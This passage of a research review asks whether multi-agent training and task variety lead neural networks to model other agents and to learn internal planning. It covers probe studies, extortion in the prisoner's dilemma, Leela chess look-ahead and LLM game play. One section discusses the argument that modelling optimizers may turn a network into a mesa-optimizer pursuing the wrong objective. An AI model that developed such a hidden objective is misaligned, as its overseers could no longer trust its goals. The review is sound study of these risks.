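A probe can also succeed partly for reasons unrelated to training. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify an agent's opponent from the agent's internal activity. They then repeated the test on a recurrent network with random parameters. In two of the three games, the classifier could still identify opponents to some extent, because different opponents produce different events and a recurrent network retains traces of recent events even without training. The classifier did better with the trained networks in all three games.

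Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on random numbers, which is an easier baseline to beat than an untrained network. Traces of this kind may explain why probes could read a partner's speed even in agents trained with only one partner. They can't easily explain the differences between conditions, because all the probed agents had the same kind of memory. The comparison between agents with and without influence is therefore better evidence than the accuracy of any single probe.

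The researchers also trained each agent five times per layout and kept the highest-scoring run, so their results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often. The researchers did not alter the stored information to see whether the agent's choices changed, as Bush and colleagues had done with the Sokoban agent's plans.

### Foraging against a rival in fog

Even a good model of another agent isn't always useful. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, built an opponent model into an agent and measured when it helped. Because they built the model in, their experiment doesn't test whether an agent would learn one on its own.

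Two agents competed for food on an 11-by-11 grid. They could see only two squares away in thick fog and five in thin fog, and could not see through walls. One map had five pieces of food close together, and the other had seven spread out behind walls. Both maps were symmetric, so evenly matched players should each get half the food, called the game value, which is 2.5 pieces on the first map and 3.5 on the second.

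The opponent model took the agent's recent observations and produced a heat map of where the opponent was probably heading. After each game, the program looked up each food the opponent had reached and used it as the model's training target for the steps leading up to it. Petran and Edelkamp had to train the model in advance on games between scripted players. Without this pretraining, its early heat maps were little better than noise, and the part of the network that chose moves learned to ignore them permanently.

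On the map with scattered food, using the more reliable training method, agents with the model recovered 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, while ordinary agents recovered 77% and 88%. The researchers then tested both kinds of agent against opponents they had not trained with, and also tested the agents with the model after blanking its heat map. The table gives the average advantage over ordinary agents, in pieces of food.

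| Opponent | Fog | Advantage with the model | Advantage with the heat map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Training opponent | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| New forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The advantage carried over to a new forager that picked a piece of food at random and headed for it. In thick fog, however, the advantage varied between training runs by as much as its average size. The forager was also new only to the part of the agent that chose moves, because the opponent model's training had already included similar players.

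The advantage almost vanished against the tracker, which saw the whole map and went for food near the agent to keep the agent from getting it. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the agent can't see where a forager is heading, while a tracker's destination depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows.

Against the training opponent, blanking the heat map cut the agent's average from 3.33 pieces of food to 2.23 in thick fog, but only from 3.50 to 3.02 in thin fog. This suggests the agent relied on the model more when it could see less. These drops probably overstate how much the map helped, because the agent had never trained with a blank map and may have been confused by it.

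The benefit also mostly disappeared on the map with plentiful food in cases where ordinary agents trained successfully. On that map, an agent that loses a race for one piece of food can quickly get another, so it gains little from knowing where its rival is going.

With a less reliable training method, which updated the network from one step of reward at a time rather than three, the model helped instead by making training more stable, and the finished agents hardly needed its predictions. Some ordinary agents failed to learn properly, but none of the agents with the model did. On the map with plentiful food, in thick fog, the agents with the model had an advantage of 0.57 pieces against the training opponent, and they kept 0.53 pieces of that advantage when the heat map was blank.

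These results come from only three training runs per condition, and the comparison wasn't quite fair because the opponent model received a history of observations that the ordinary agent did not. When both kinds of agent also received a map of where the food and the opponent were likely to be, the advantage against the training opponent on the scattered map fell from 0.96 pieces to 0.04 in thin fog, and from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog (averaged over both training methods). Part of the original benefit therefore came from having more information, and in thin fog, knowing roughly where the opponent was helped nearly as much as predicting where it was going.

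### Why company is not enough

The cooking and foraging experiments address different questions, but both suggest that training with other agents creates little pressure to model them unless they have hidden traits that affect the best action. The cook without influence had varied partners but could make little use of knowing their speed. The forager on the map with plentiful food could not see where its rival was heading, but the rival's destination seldom mattered.

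Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, tested how much it matters that the trait is hidden. Their agent gathered fruit with a teammate that might want different fruit, so it had to decide whether to cooperate. The researchers varied the noise in a cue the agent received about the teammate's goals. Adding a component that learned to predict the teammate's actions improved the average score by 5.5% when the cue was nearly clear, 95.2% when it was noisiest and 142.6% when there was no cue. All three researchers also worked on the Overcooked study, but the task and method were different. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, report that agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also learned to adapt within an episode when they trained against varied opponents without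 being told which one they faced.

What an agent needs to know about others also depends on the task. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared built-in models that predict different things, such as an opponent's next action or a future state of the game. A model that predicted future states was among the best in a foraging game, but in one version of a predator-and-prey game it did worse than using no opponent model. The performance gaps between methods generally widened as opponents became more varied.

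This condition may help explain why group size predicts brain size so poorly outside primates. Group size doesn't measure whether differences between an animal's companions affect what it should do. A squid in a school may do well by following the same rule whichever squid is beside it, but a baboon that needs an ally in a fight has to know which animals will help. These experiments therefore fit the version of the social-brain hypothesis based on bonded relationships better than the version based on group size.

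It also means that non-social problems can create the same pressure. For example, where a monkey should go depends on whether a tree's fruit is ripe, which is hidden. Like the tree, Mon-Williams's partners and Petran and Edelkamp's opponents did not learn from the agent's behaviour. An agent that models them has to infer something hidden, but it doesn't have to keep up with a rival that is modelling it in return, as it would in Humphrey's ratchet.

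Whether a commercial language model learns to model other agents depends more on the details of its multi-agent training than on the number of agents. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator trains with subagents whose parameters are frozen. If those subagents are all equally good at every job, the orchestrator can learn once how they behave and store that as a fact about its environment. It would have more reason to model them individually if they differed in skill, it had to discover those differences during the job, and giving a subtask to the wrong one made the job fail.

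## Do models of other agents amount to internal planning?

An agent can model another agent without planning. In Overcooked, the agent that inferred its partner's speed could have applied a simple rule to that information, such as to give its partner whichever job the partner does faster. Humphrey was describing something harder when he compared social life to looking ahead in chess.

The prisoner's dilemma helps show what lies in between. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Suppose an agent plays many rounds against an opponent that copies the agent's previous move. The table lists four things the agent might do, from least to most demanding.

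| What the agent does | In this game | Learned optimization? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes a trait | Stores the fact that this opponent retaliates | No | A probe reads the trait better from the trained network than from an untrained one |
| Predicts the next move | Expects cooperation after cooperating itself | No | A probe reads the coming move, and changing the stored prediction changes what the agent does |
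| Adapts to a best response | Cooperates with this opponent but defects against one that always cooperates | Yes, in the broad sense | Scores against unfamiliar opponents rise during a game while the parameters stay fixed |
| Searches over moves and replies | Compares sequences several rounds long and starts the best one | Yes, and the network is a mesa-optimizer | The network stores future moves and replies, compares alternatives by their results, and acts differently when researchers alter them |

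An agent that adapts is learning within the game, but it isn't necessarily a mesa-optimizer. It could recognise the type of opponent and use a response stored during training.

An agent that searches ahead may choose different moves from one that doesn't. Suppose three rounds remain and the opponent is about to cooperate. Defecting every time earns 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 points and cooperating every time earns 3, but cooperating twice and then defecting earns 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. An agent that compares only the payoffs for the next round will defect immediately, while one that compares all eight sequences of moves will find the one worth 4 points. An agent with a stored rule to cooperate with retaliators until the last round would play that sequence too, so good play alone can't show that an agent searches. The three planning criteria that Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban are needed here too, with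 the opponent's replies as part of the plan.

These abilities don't have to develop in order. An agent can search without encoding anything about a particular opponent if it assumes every opponent will choose the best reply.

### Does modelling an optimizer produce one?

David Manheim, who has written about how systems with several AI agents fail, argued in response to Hubinger and colleagues that multi-agent settings encourage mesa-optimization. The other agents are optimizers of some kind, and Manheim thought a learning system could succeed in such settings only by modelling them, at least implicitly. He had already considered opponent models dangerous because they are always approximate. If modelling optimizers also pushes a network towards becoming one, the network could pursue the wrong objective even when its training objective is right.

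The claim that success requires a model of other agents is too strong, because agents can often do well by treating others as part of the environment. The other half of the argument depends on Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture that a network trained to predict humans could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. They also suggested that predicting human decisions might require a process similar to human judgment, with its own internal motives. The network would then be producing answers in a humanlike way itself, rather than consulting a model of a person. A defender of this second idea called it speculative and expected it to apply mainly to distinctly human tasks, such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases.

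One objection to Manheim's argument is that a network can contain a model of an optimizer without being an optimizer itself. A regular passenger may know that a driver's satnav picks the motorway outside rush hour, and can predict its choice without comparing routes. On unfamiliar roads, the passenger would have to work out which route is fastest. Manheim's argument is therefore most convincing when a network has to predict capable agents in new situations, where remembering their habits is not enough.

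Even a network that simulates another agent's search might use the result only to predict what that agent will do. One reader objected that such a network would contain an optimizer rather than be one. The reply was that if the machinery is entirely inside the network, the network can use it for any purpose. This shows that the network could reuse the search, but not that training would lead it to. Gradient descent would have to connect the search to the network's own choices, and would tend to do so only if that improved the score.

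This connection may be easiest to make in self-play. The opponent has the same abilities as the agent and the opposite goal, so a computation that finds good replies for the opponent could also find good moves for the agent.

### How extortion led to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, for 100 rounds per episode. In half of the episodes, an agent played another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed strategy defined by five probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and did not tell the agent which kind of opponent it faced.

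The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other, although agents that each maximise their own reward in this game often end up defecting. The researchers then tried two changes to the training, and both led to mutual defection. In one version, they gave the agent its fixed opponent's five probabilities, or a signal that it was playing another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents trained only against another learner. Cooperation therefore depended on agents facing varied opponents and having to work out which one they were playing. An agent that knows when it is facing a learner can always defect in those games and still play well against other opponents.

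To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during the episode and settle on the best response. The researchers then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the benefit.

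In an invented example, an extortionist always defects after the other player defects, but cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates. A player who always defects soon earns 0 points a round, while one who always cooperates averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so an adaptive player learns to cooperate. The extortionist then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation.

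In the last stage, Weis and colleagues trained two extortionists against each other, who became more cooperative. This can happen with the invented numbers because cooperating always lowers a player's score by 1 point in the current round, but makes an extortionist opponent 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which adds an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. Two extortionists therefore both gain by cooperating more.

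This explanation builds on *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), which used two separate kinds of agent. "Naive" agents updated their parameters between episodes, while "learning-aware" agents saw several episodes in a row and could learn to influence those updates. Weis and colleagues needed only one kind, because each agent adapted quickly during an episode and changed its parameters slowly over many episodes.

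### Built-in look-ahead

Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms, and only one of them has look-ahead built in. In Predictive Policy Improvement, a recurrent network predicts observations, actions and rewards. Before each move, the program uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, and then chooses with

chance of an action ∝ network's own chance of that action × e^(0.01 × expected reward in the simulations)

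Each adjustment is small. If the network would cooperate half the time and the simulations favour cooperating by 10 points, the chance of cooperating rises only to 52.5%. The researchers retrain the network on the resulting games over 30 phases, so these small changes can add up.

This agent considers future moves and replies only because its designers programmed it to, so its look-ahead is not evidence of learned planning. Neither is the prediction component that DeepMind built into AdA.

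The other algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is model-free and trains a similar recurrent network to choose moves directly from the history of the game. These agents also learned to adapt, extort and cooperate, so none of these behaviours requires built-in look-ahead. But they were less stable. When two A2C extortionists trained against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs later went back to defecting.

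The A2C agent may have learned extortion without planning during the game, even though extortion involves giving up some points now to influence what the other player does later. Over many training episodes, gradient descent could have strengthened a habit that happened to earn more points later. The A2C extortionist earned about 1.25 points a round with a fairly irregular strategy, which could be a complicated set of habits fitted to one frozen opponent. The researchers did not look for plans inside the network. Their experiment is good evidence that varied opponents can produce in-context adaptation, but it doesn't show whether such opponents can produce search.

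### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a better place to look for search over moves and replies. The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the part of the network that chooses moves. This part processes the position once and picks a move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network.

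The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a much smaller network did not. Each solution had at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. Leela's network stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could change its activity one square at a time. They replaced the activity on a square with activity from a slightly altered position in which the first move was no longer good.

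Changing the network's activations for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one middle layer, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the chance of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered on the board, would typically have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square.

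The evidence about the opponent's reply is much weaker, since changing the square where the reply would land did not have a similarly large effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter much, because they chose puzzles in which even the small network could usually predict it. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent moved to the same square as the player's first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. Leela might have learned patterns that link a sacrifice to the winning move after it, without working out the reply each time.

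Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer puzzles and found traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves. Probes could read some information about the opponent's replies. But when a reply landed on a square not shared with other moves, changing the network's activity at that square had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice.

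Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time, so they could not say whether Leela compared alternatives. Cruz tested this with 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting Leela's activations at the square of a later move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the value Leela gives a first move depends partly on what would follow, as it would in search, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

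*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence that a possible reply affects the choice of move. The researchers studied a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn. One of Black's rooks would protect the pawn if a knight were not in the way. When they changed the network's activity to represent the rook as protecting the pawn, the chance of playing the winning move fell from 29% to 9%. This test covers one reply in one position, and a learned rule against taking protected pieces with the queen could have the same effect.

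For many positions, they also compared the internal features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) that most influenced the network's top two moves. On average, the two moves shared only about 7% of these features. The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, instead of following one line of play to its end before starting the next.

### Finding a move and not playing it

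Even when a network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen at each layer if the remaining layers had made no changes. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer had picked the winning move but the final layer chose another. About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually made a quieter move instead.

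Leela still looked ahead in these positions. Probes could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, and blocking the flow of information from that move made Leela less likely to play the right first move. When the researchers altered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The original weighting is probably useful in ordinary games, but in these positions it overrode a correct calculation.

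Similarly, in the position that Lin and colleagues studied, the network slightly preferred another move to immediate checkmate. When they suppressed its detection of one of White's own pawns, which was irrelevant to the checkmate, the chance of the checkmating move rose from 29% to 91%. A plan inside a network is therefore weak evidence about the network's behaviour unless researchers also check when the plan determines the move.

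It is also unclear how much of Leela's look-ahead comes from having an opponent. Leela's training games come from self-play, but the network learns to predict how often a tree search over moves and replies examined each possible move. A network trained to imitate a search through a one-player puzzle might learn to look ahead in the same way. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that training a network to imitate a search is poorly suited to playing without one, which might help explain why the network's own calculations don't always determine its move.

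The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so it cannot learn a particular opponent's habits during a game and looks ahead without a model of that individual. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma adapted to individual opponents but showed no sign of learned search. None of these experiments found a network that learned both to look ahead and to adapt to individuals.

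### Language models in strategic games

Language models can write out moves and replies before choosing, which makes their search easier to inspect. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the sequences of moves that models considered in their written reasoning and tested how well those sequences predicted the moves they chose. A model that uses its whole search tree should judge each first move by the best position it can reach after the opponent's best replies. The study found that the models did not act on their deeper search. They could write out a longer line of play and still choose as if only the immediate position mattered.

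Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played repeated two-action games, a three-player version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers separated two steps that a game score would combine: using observations to form a belief about a hidden fact, and choosing an action that makes sense given that belief. They define a belief as whatever a linear probe can read about the hidden fact just before the model acts.

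In four of five tests, the probes gave more accurate answers than the models did when asked directly. A similar probe given only the information in the prompt estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well, but it was close to chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced when that required more steps. So in at least some cases, the probes weren't just computing the answer from the information in the prompt.

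The beliefs became less reliable as the inference got harder. When the prompt described the opponent's two possible strategies, probes of the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each type of opponent used different strategies in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. The models also updated their beliefs less accurately as games went on. By round 10 of the repeated games, the correlation between their updates and those calculated using probability theory had fallen by more than half.

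The models also made poor use of the beliefs they had. Suppose action A earns 6 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 3 points if the opponent plays A and 7 if the opponent plays B. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A earns an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points and B earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2. A model that expects this should play A. Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for each game, using the belief they had read from the model, and found that the resulting choice would have increased the expected payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, these choices would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play.

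Changing the beliefs had only a modest effect on what the models did. In the repeated games, pushing a model's internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent moved its choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The models also favoured whichever action was labelled "A". Stating the belief in the prompt changed their choices more but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

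The probe may have found only part of the information the models use to choose, which would help explain why changing that part had only a modest effect. The payoff result doesn't depend on this, since it shows the model had enough information available to play better. The researchers also found that, in some cases, the larger models chose the best response more often when the opponent's type was harder to read from the models' activity. These models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first identifying its type.

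The opponents in the repeated games used fixed strategies that ignored previous rounds, so looking ahead to their replies would not have helped. These games test whether a model acts sensibly on what it has inferred, which should be easier than searching through moves and replies. The researchers also told the models to answer with only the letter of an action, so the models could not reason in writing. Newer models did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action almost disappeared in games with two actions but returned when the researchers added a third.

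## Have task variety and multi-agent interaction been compared directly?

Task variety and multi-agent interaction have been compared only in part. Some studies vary the number of tasks and others vary the agents a network trains with, but none of the studies that come closest to a direct comparison trained the same network under every combination of the two or tested for internal planning.

### The experiment that would compare them

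A direct comparison needs four groups of networks. Two would train alone, one on a few tasks and one on many. The other two would train on the same two sets of tasks with other agents present. Researchers would then test all four as Bush's team tested the Sokoban agent, by reading plans from each network's activity and altering them. The scores below are invented, and show how often altering a plan changes a network's behaviour as predicted.

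| | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10% | 50% |
| With other agents | 20% | 60% |

In this example, variety adds 40 points with or without other agents, and other agents add 10 points whether the tasks are few or many. If the score with both were 90% instead of 60%, other agents would add 40 points when tasks are varied but still only 10 when they are few. Researchers need all four groups to detect a combined effect like this.

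The groups would also need the same amount of training, which is hard to arrange. Choe and colleagues found that one network trained on several multi-agent games matched or beat networks that specialised in a single game. Both kinds of network got the same amount of practice at the game being tested, but the generalist trained for 400 million steps in total and each specialist for about 100 million. Self-play also makes training harder to match, because a network that plays both sides learns from every player's moves.

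To match the variety that other agents add, the groups that train alone could face recordings of rivals' moves from another agent's games. These recordings couldn't react to the agent in training.

### The case for interaction

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the value of a rival with a solitary version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place the stones along the edge, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia. Each player's improvement gives the other a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of problems an autocurriculum, and cite Humphrey's theory as an example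 from human evolution.

Autocurricula would also spare researchers from having to design new environments by hand. But the Go example is an uneven comparison because the solitary game is so easy. Sokoban is also a one-player game, and a program can keep generating new levels for it. The Go example shows that a rival can make a trivial task hard, but it doesn't show that solitary learners must run out of things to learn.

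Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that AI progress will depend less on absorbing existing data and more on generating new data. An agent alone in a small, unchanging world soon repeats whatever works and stops encountering anything new. If there are other agents, they keep changing the world it learns from. They accept that designers can also make an environment adapt to a single agent.

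Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also concede that today's multi-agent algorithms don't produce the open-ended innovation they hope for. In two-player zero-sum games, highly skilled players are left with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle. They therefore expect more from combining competition with lasting relationships, learning from others and culture. But a more intelligent group need not have more intelligent members. They point out that insects in highly cooperative colonies evolved specialised castes with smaller brains, which resembles the effect of cooperation in González-Forero and Gardner's model.

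### Hide-and-seek

An experiment at OpenAI produced a clear example of an autocurriculum. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a point at each step if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, while seekers received the opposite. Nobody earned anything for using the objects. Strategies appeared in six stages:

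1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them in place.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then rode the box to the shelter, which the simulated physics allowed.
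6. Hiders began locking all the spare boxes before building.

This sequence depended on the environment as well as on competition. When Baker and colleagues removed the randomly placed walls and rooms, the agents went through only four stages, or two if each team had a single player. Fixing the number and shape of the boxes made no difference as long as the walls remained. These results suggest that interaction and variety work together, but they aren't a clean test of variety, because the agents also lost walls they could build shelters against.

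The researchers then continued training the agents on five new tasks. They compared these agents with some that started from scratch and others that had first trained with a curiosity reward for reaching situations they had rarely encountered.

| New task | Effect of training on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
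| Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, since the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily. Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning, but on the two building tasks, first-stage agents, which had not yet used tools, did about as well as later ones. The arms race may have improved memory and navigation, but it produced little general skill at building.

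The curiosity comparison does not isolate the effect of other agents, because the curious agents pursued a different reward and some of them trained in groups of up to three, while others trained alone. A better comparison group would have practised many solitary tasks with clear goals, such as finding hidden objects or blocking doorways.

### Many games and many players at once

DeepMind's XLand is the most ambitious attempt to train agents on a wide variety of tasks with other players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define each task as

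task = world + a goal for each player + the other players' policies

The world sets the terrain and the starting positions of the objects and players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see an opponent. Players know their own goals but not each other's, and the games range from fully cooperative to fully competitive.

Stooke and colleagues trained an agent on 700,000 games, then showed it playing Capture the Flag, which was not among them. The agent could score in every test level that people could solve. Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not work, so the researchers kept adjusting the mix to suit the agents' current ability. This is good evidence for variety, especially when the difficulty is right. But the worlds, goals and other players all varied together, and each generation of agents supplied new players for the next, so we cannot tell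 from this result how much the other players contributed.

The tests do not separate the effects of task variety and multi-agent interaction either. All the automatically generated test games had two or three players. In some, the other player was a program that never moved, which is close to playing alone, but the agent had still trained with active players. Separating the effects would have required training another agent on the same worlds and goals with only motionless players.

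XLand is also poorly suited to testing whether agents learn to plan, because the designers built part of what planning requires into the agent's network. When a goal could be met in several ways, a component of the network estimated the future reward from each option and directed attention to the best one.

### Varying levels and companions separately

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the two-by-two design. It uses four games: gathering apples that regrow only if players leave other apples nearby, navigating traffic, a version of Overcooked, and Capture the Flag.

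In the first experiment, every player was a copy of one agent, and the number of training levels ranged from one to 10,000. Training on more levels improved performance on new levels in all four games. With around 1,000 training levels, agents performed almost equally well on new and familiar levels. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that learned from recorded data also did better on new tasks when they trained on more tasks.

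In McKee's second experiment, agents trained on a single level in populations of one to eight, or up to 16 in Capture the Flag. Agents in larger populations behaved more differently from one another in every game, but they scored higher only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 for a single agent to 1,145 for a population of 16. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means the higher-rated side should win about 91% of the time.

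Varied levels helped in all four games, but this does not show that they matter more than varied companions, because the researchers tested the effect of levels on new levels and the effect of companions on the level the agents had trained on. The study also has no group that trained alone, and it never combined the largest set of levels with the largest population.

Scores in shared games can also be misleading. In the apple game, the highest scores went to agents trained on one level that played with companions trained on 10,000. The reverse pairing produced the lowest scores. An agent's score depended partly on how its companions behaved, so it did not directly measure the agent's own ability.

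### Self-play and reasoning in language models

Recent experiments have tested whether playing against other agents improves a language model's reasoning on unrelated problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. They tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 34.0% on the benchmarks before this training and improved in every case.

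| | Kuhn poker only | All three games |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded games | 37.4% | 39.7% |
| Self-play | 43.4% | 44.5% |

The table resembles the two-by-two design, but its rows differ in training method as well as in whether the model had a rival. The self-play models learned from the results of their own attempts, while the others copied finished games. Self-play beat imitation by 6.0 and 4.8 points, but this advantage could come from reinforcement learning rather than from having a rival. The two extra games added only 2.3 and 1.1 points, though three games is a small test of variety. The comparison also lacks a copy of the same model that uses reinforcement learning to solve many different puzzles alone.

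Liu and colleagues tested whether the opponent has to improve. Training failed against an opponent that moved at random, and training against a fixed language model produced smaller gains than self-play. The win rate against one fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% early in training to 62.5%. The researchers interpret this as the model exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but real improvement would also raise the win rate. The fixed opponent may just have been too hard at first, since a model that loses every game has little to learn from. Self-play keeps the difficulty about right, but a well-chosen series of solitary tasks can do the same, as DeepMind's AdA showed.

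Models that had already received more training benefited much less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning gained 1.4. Some of the 10-point gain in the less-trained model may therefore have come from learning to use abilities it already had.

Variety also has a modest effect when models train alone. In *Forge* (2026), language models trained on ten kinds of difficult optimization problems averaged 53.6 on unrelated benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for models trained on three kinds. The models trained on ten kinds had 3.3 times less data for each, which suggests variety can make up for less practice per task, but a difference of 0.6 points is weak support for the paper's claim that variety drives generalization. In self-play, *Stratagem* (2026) reports that training on several games gave the best result on six of nine benchmarks, compared with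 training on single games.

The gains in these studies can't be compared because the models and benchmarks differ. Games can also improve reasoning without an opponent. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained alone on visual games also improved at mathematics. *GlyphBench* (2026) is better controlled. It trains copies of one model on games, mathematics or programming, then tests them all on the same reasoning problems. However, the mathematics and programming copies train on only 100 fixed problems each, so they couldn't serve as the "many tasks" group.

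*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) tries to account for the amount of training data. It compares a model trained on 17 examples of agents working as a team with versions trained on 17, 78 or 290 examples of one agent working alone. The model trained on team examples performed better for the number of tokens used. But the other agents were subagents, and the model learned by imitation. The advantage may come from seeing jobs divided into manageable parts, which wouldn't require the model to predict a rival.

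### How each kind of training can fail

In self-play, both players can keep adapting without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that favours rock teaches its opponent to favour paper, which teaches the first player to favour scissors, which brings the opponent back to rock. Leibo and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen in more complicated games if a network forgets how to beat its earlier versions. Successful programs usually avoid this by training against a large, varied collection of old versions of themselves, so they depend on variety as well as competition.

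Cooperating agents can settle into habits that work only with familiar partners, as Matiisen's agents did with their favourite landmarks. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play across many environments learned to cooperate with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. Varied environments seem to have made up for not having varied partners. This may not work when partners differ in hidden ways, since cooperation collapsed without varied opponents in Weis's experiment, and Mon-Williams's agents stored less about a partner when they trained with only one.

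Varied tasks are of little use if one simple rule solves them all. For example, a program could generate a million mazes in which every wall connects to the outer boundary, and an agent could get from entrance to exit in each one by keeping its left hand on the wall, without comparing any routes. McKee and colleagues warn that their own levels may differ in ways that don't matter to the agents. Hide-and-seek may be an example, since varying the number and shape of the boxes didn't change how many stages appeared.

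### Good performance without planning

The table shows which parts of the two-by-two design the main studies cover. "Few" and "many" are relative, because each study counts tasks differently.

| Study | Alone, few tasks | Alone, many tasks | With others, few tasks | With others, many tasks | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Curiosity reward only | No | Yes | Yes | Strategies and transfer |
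| Stooke and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Scores on new games |
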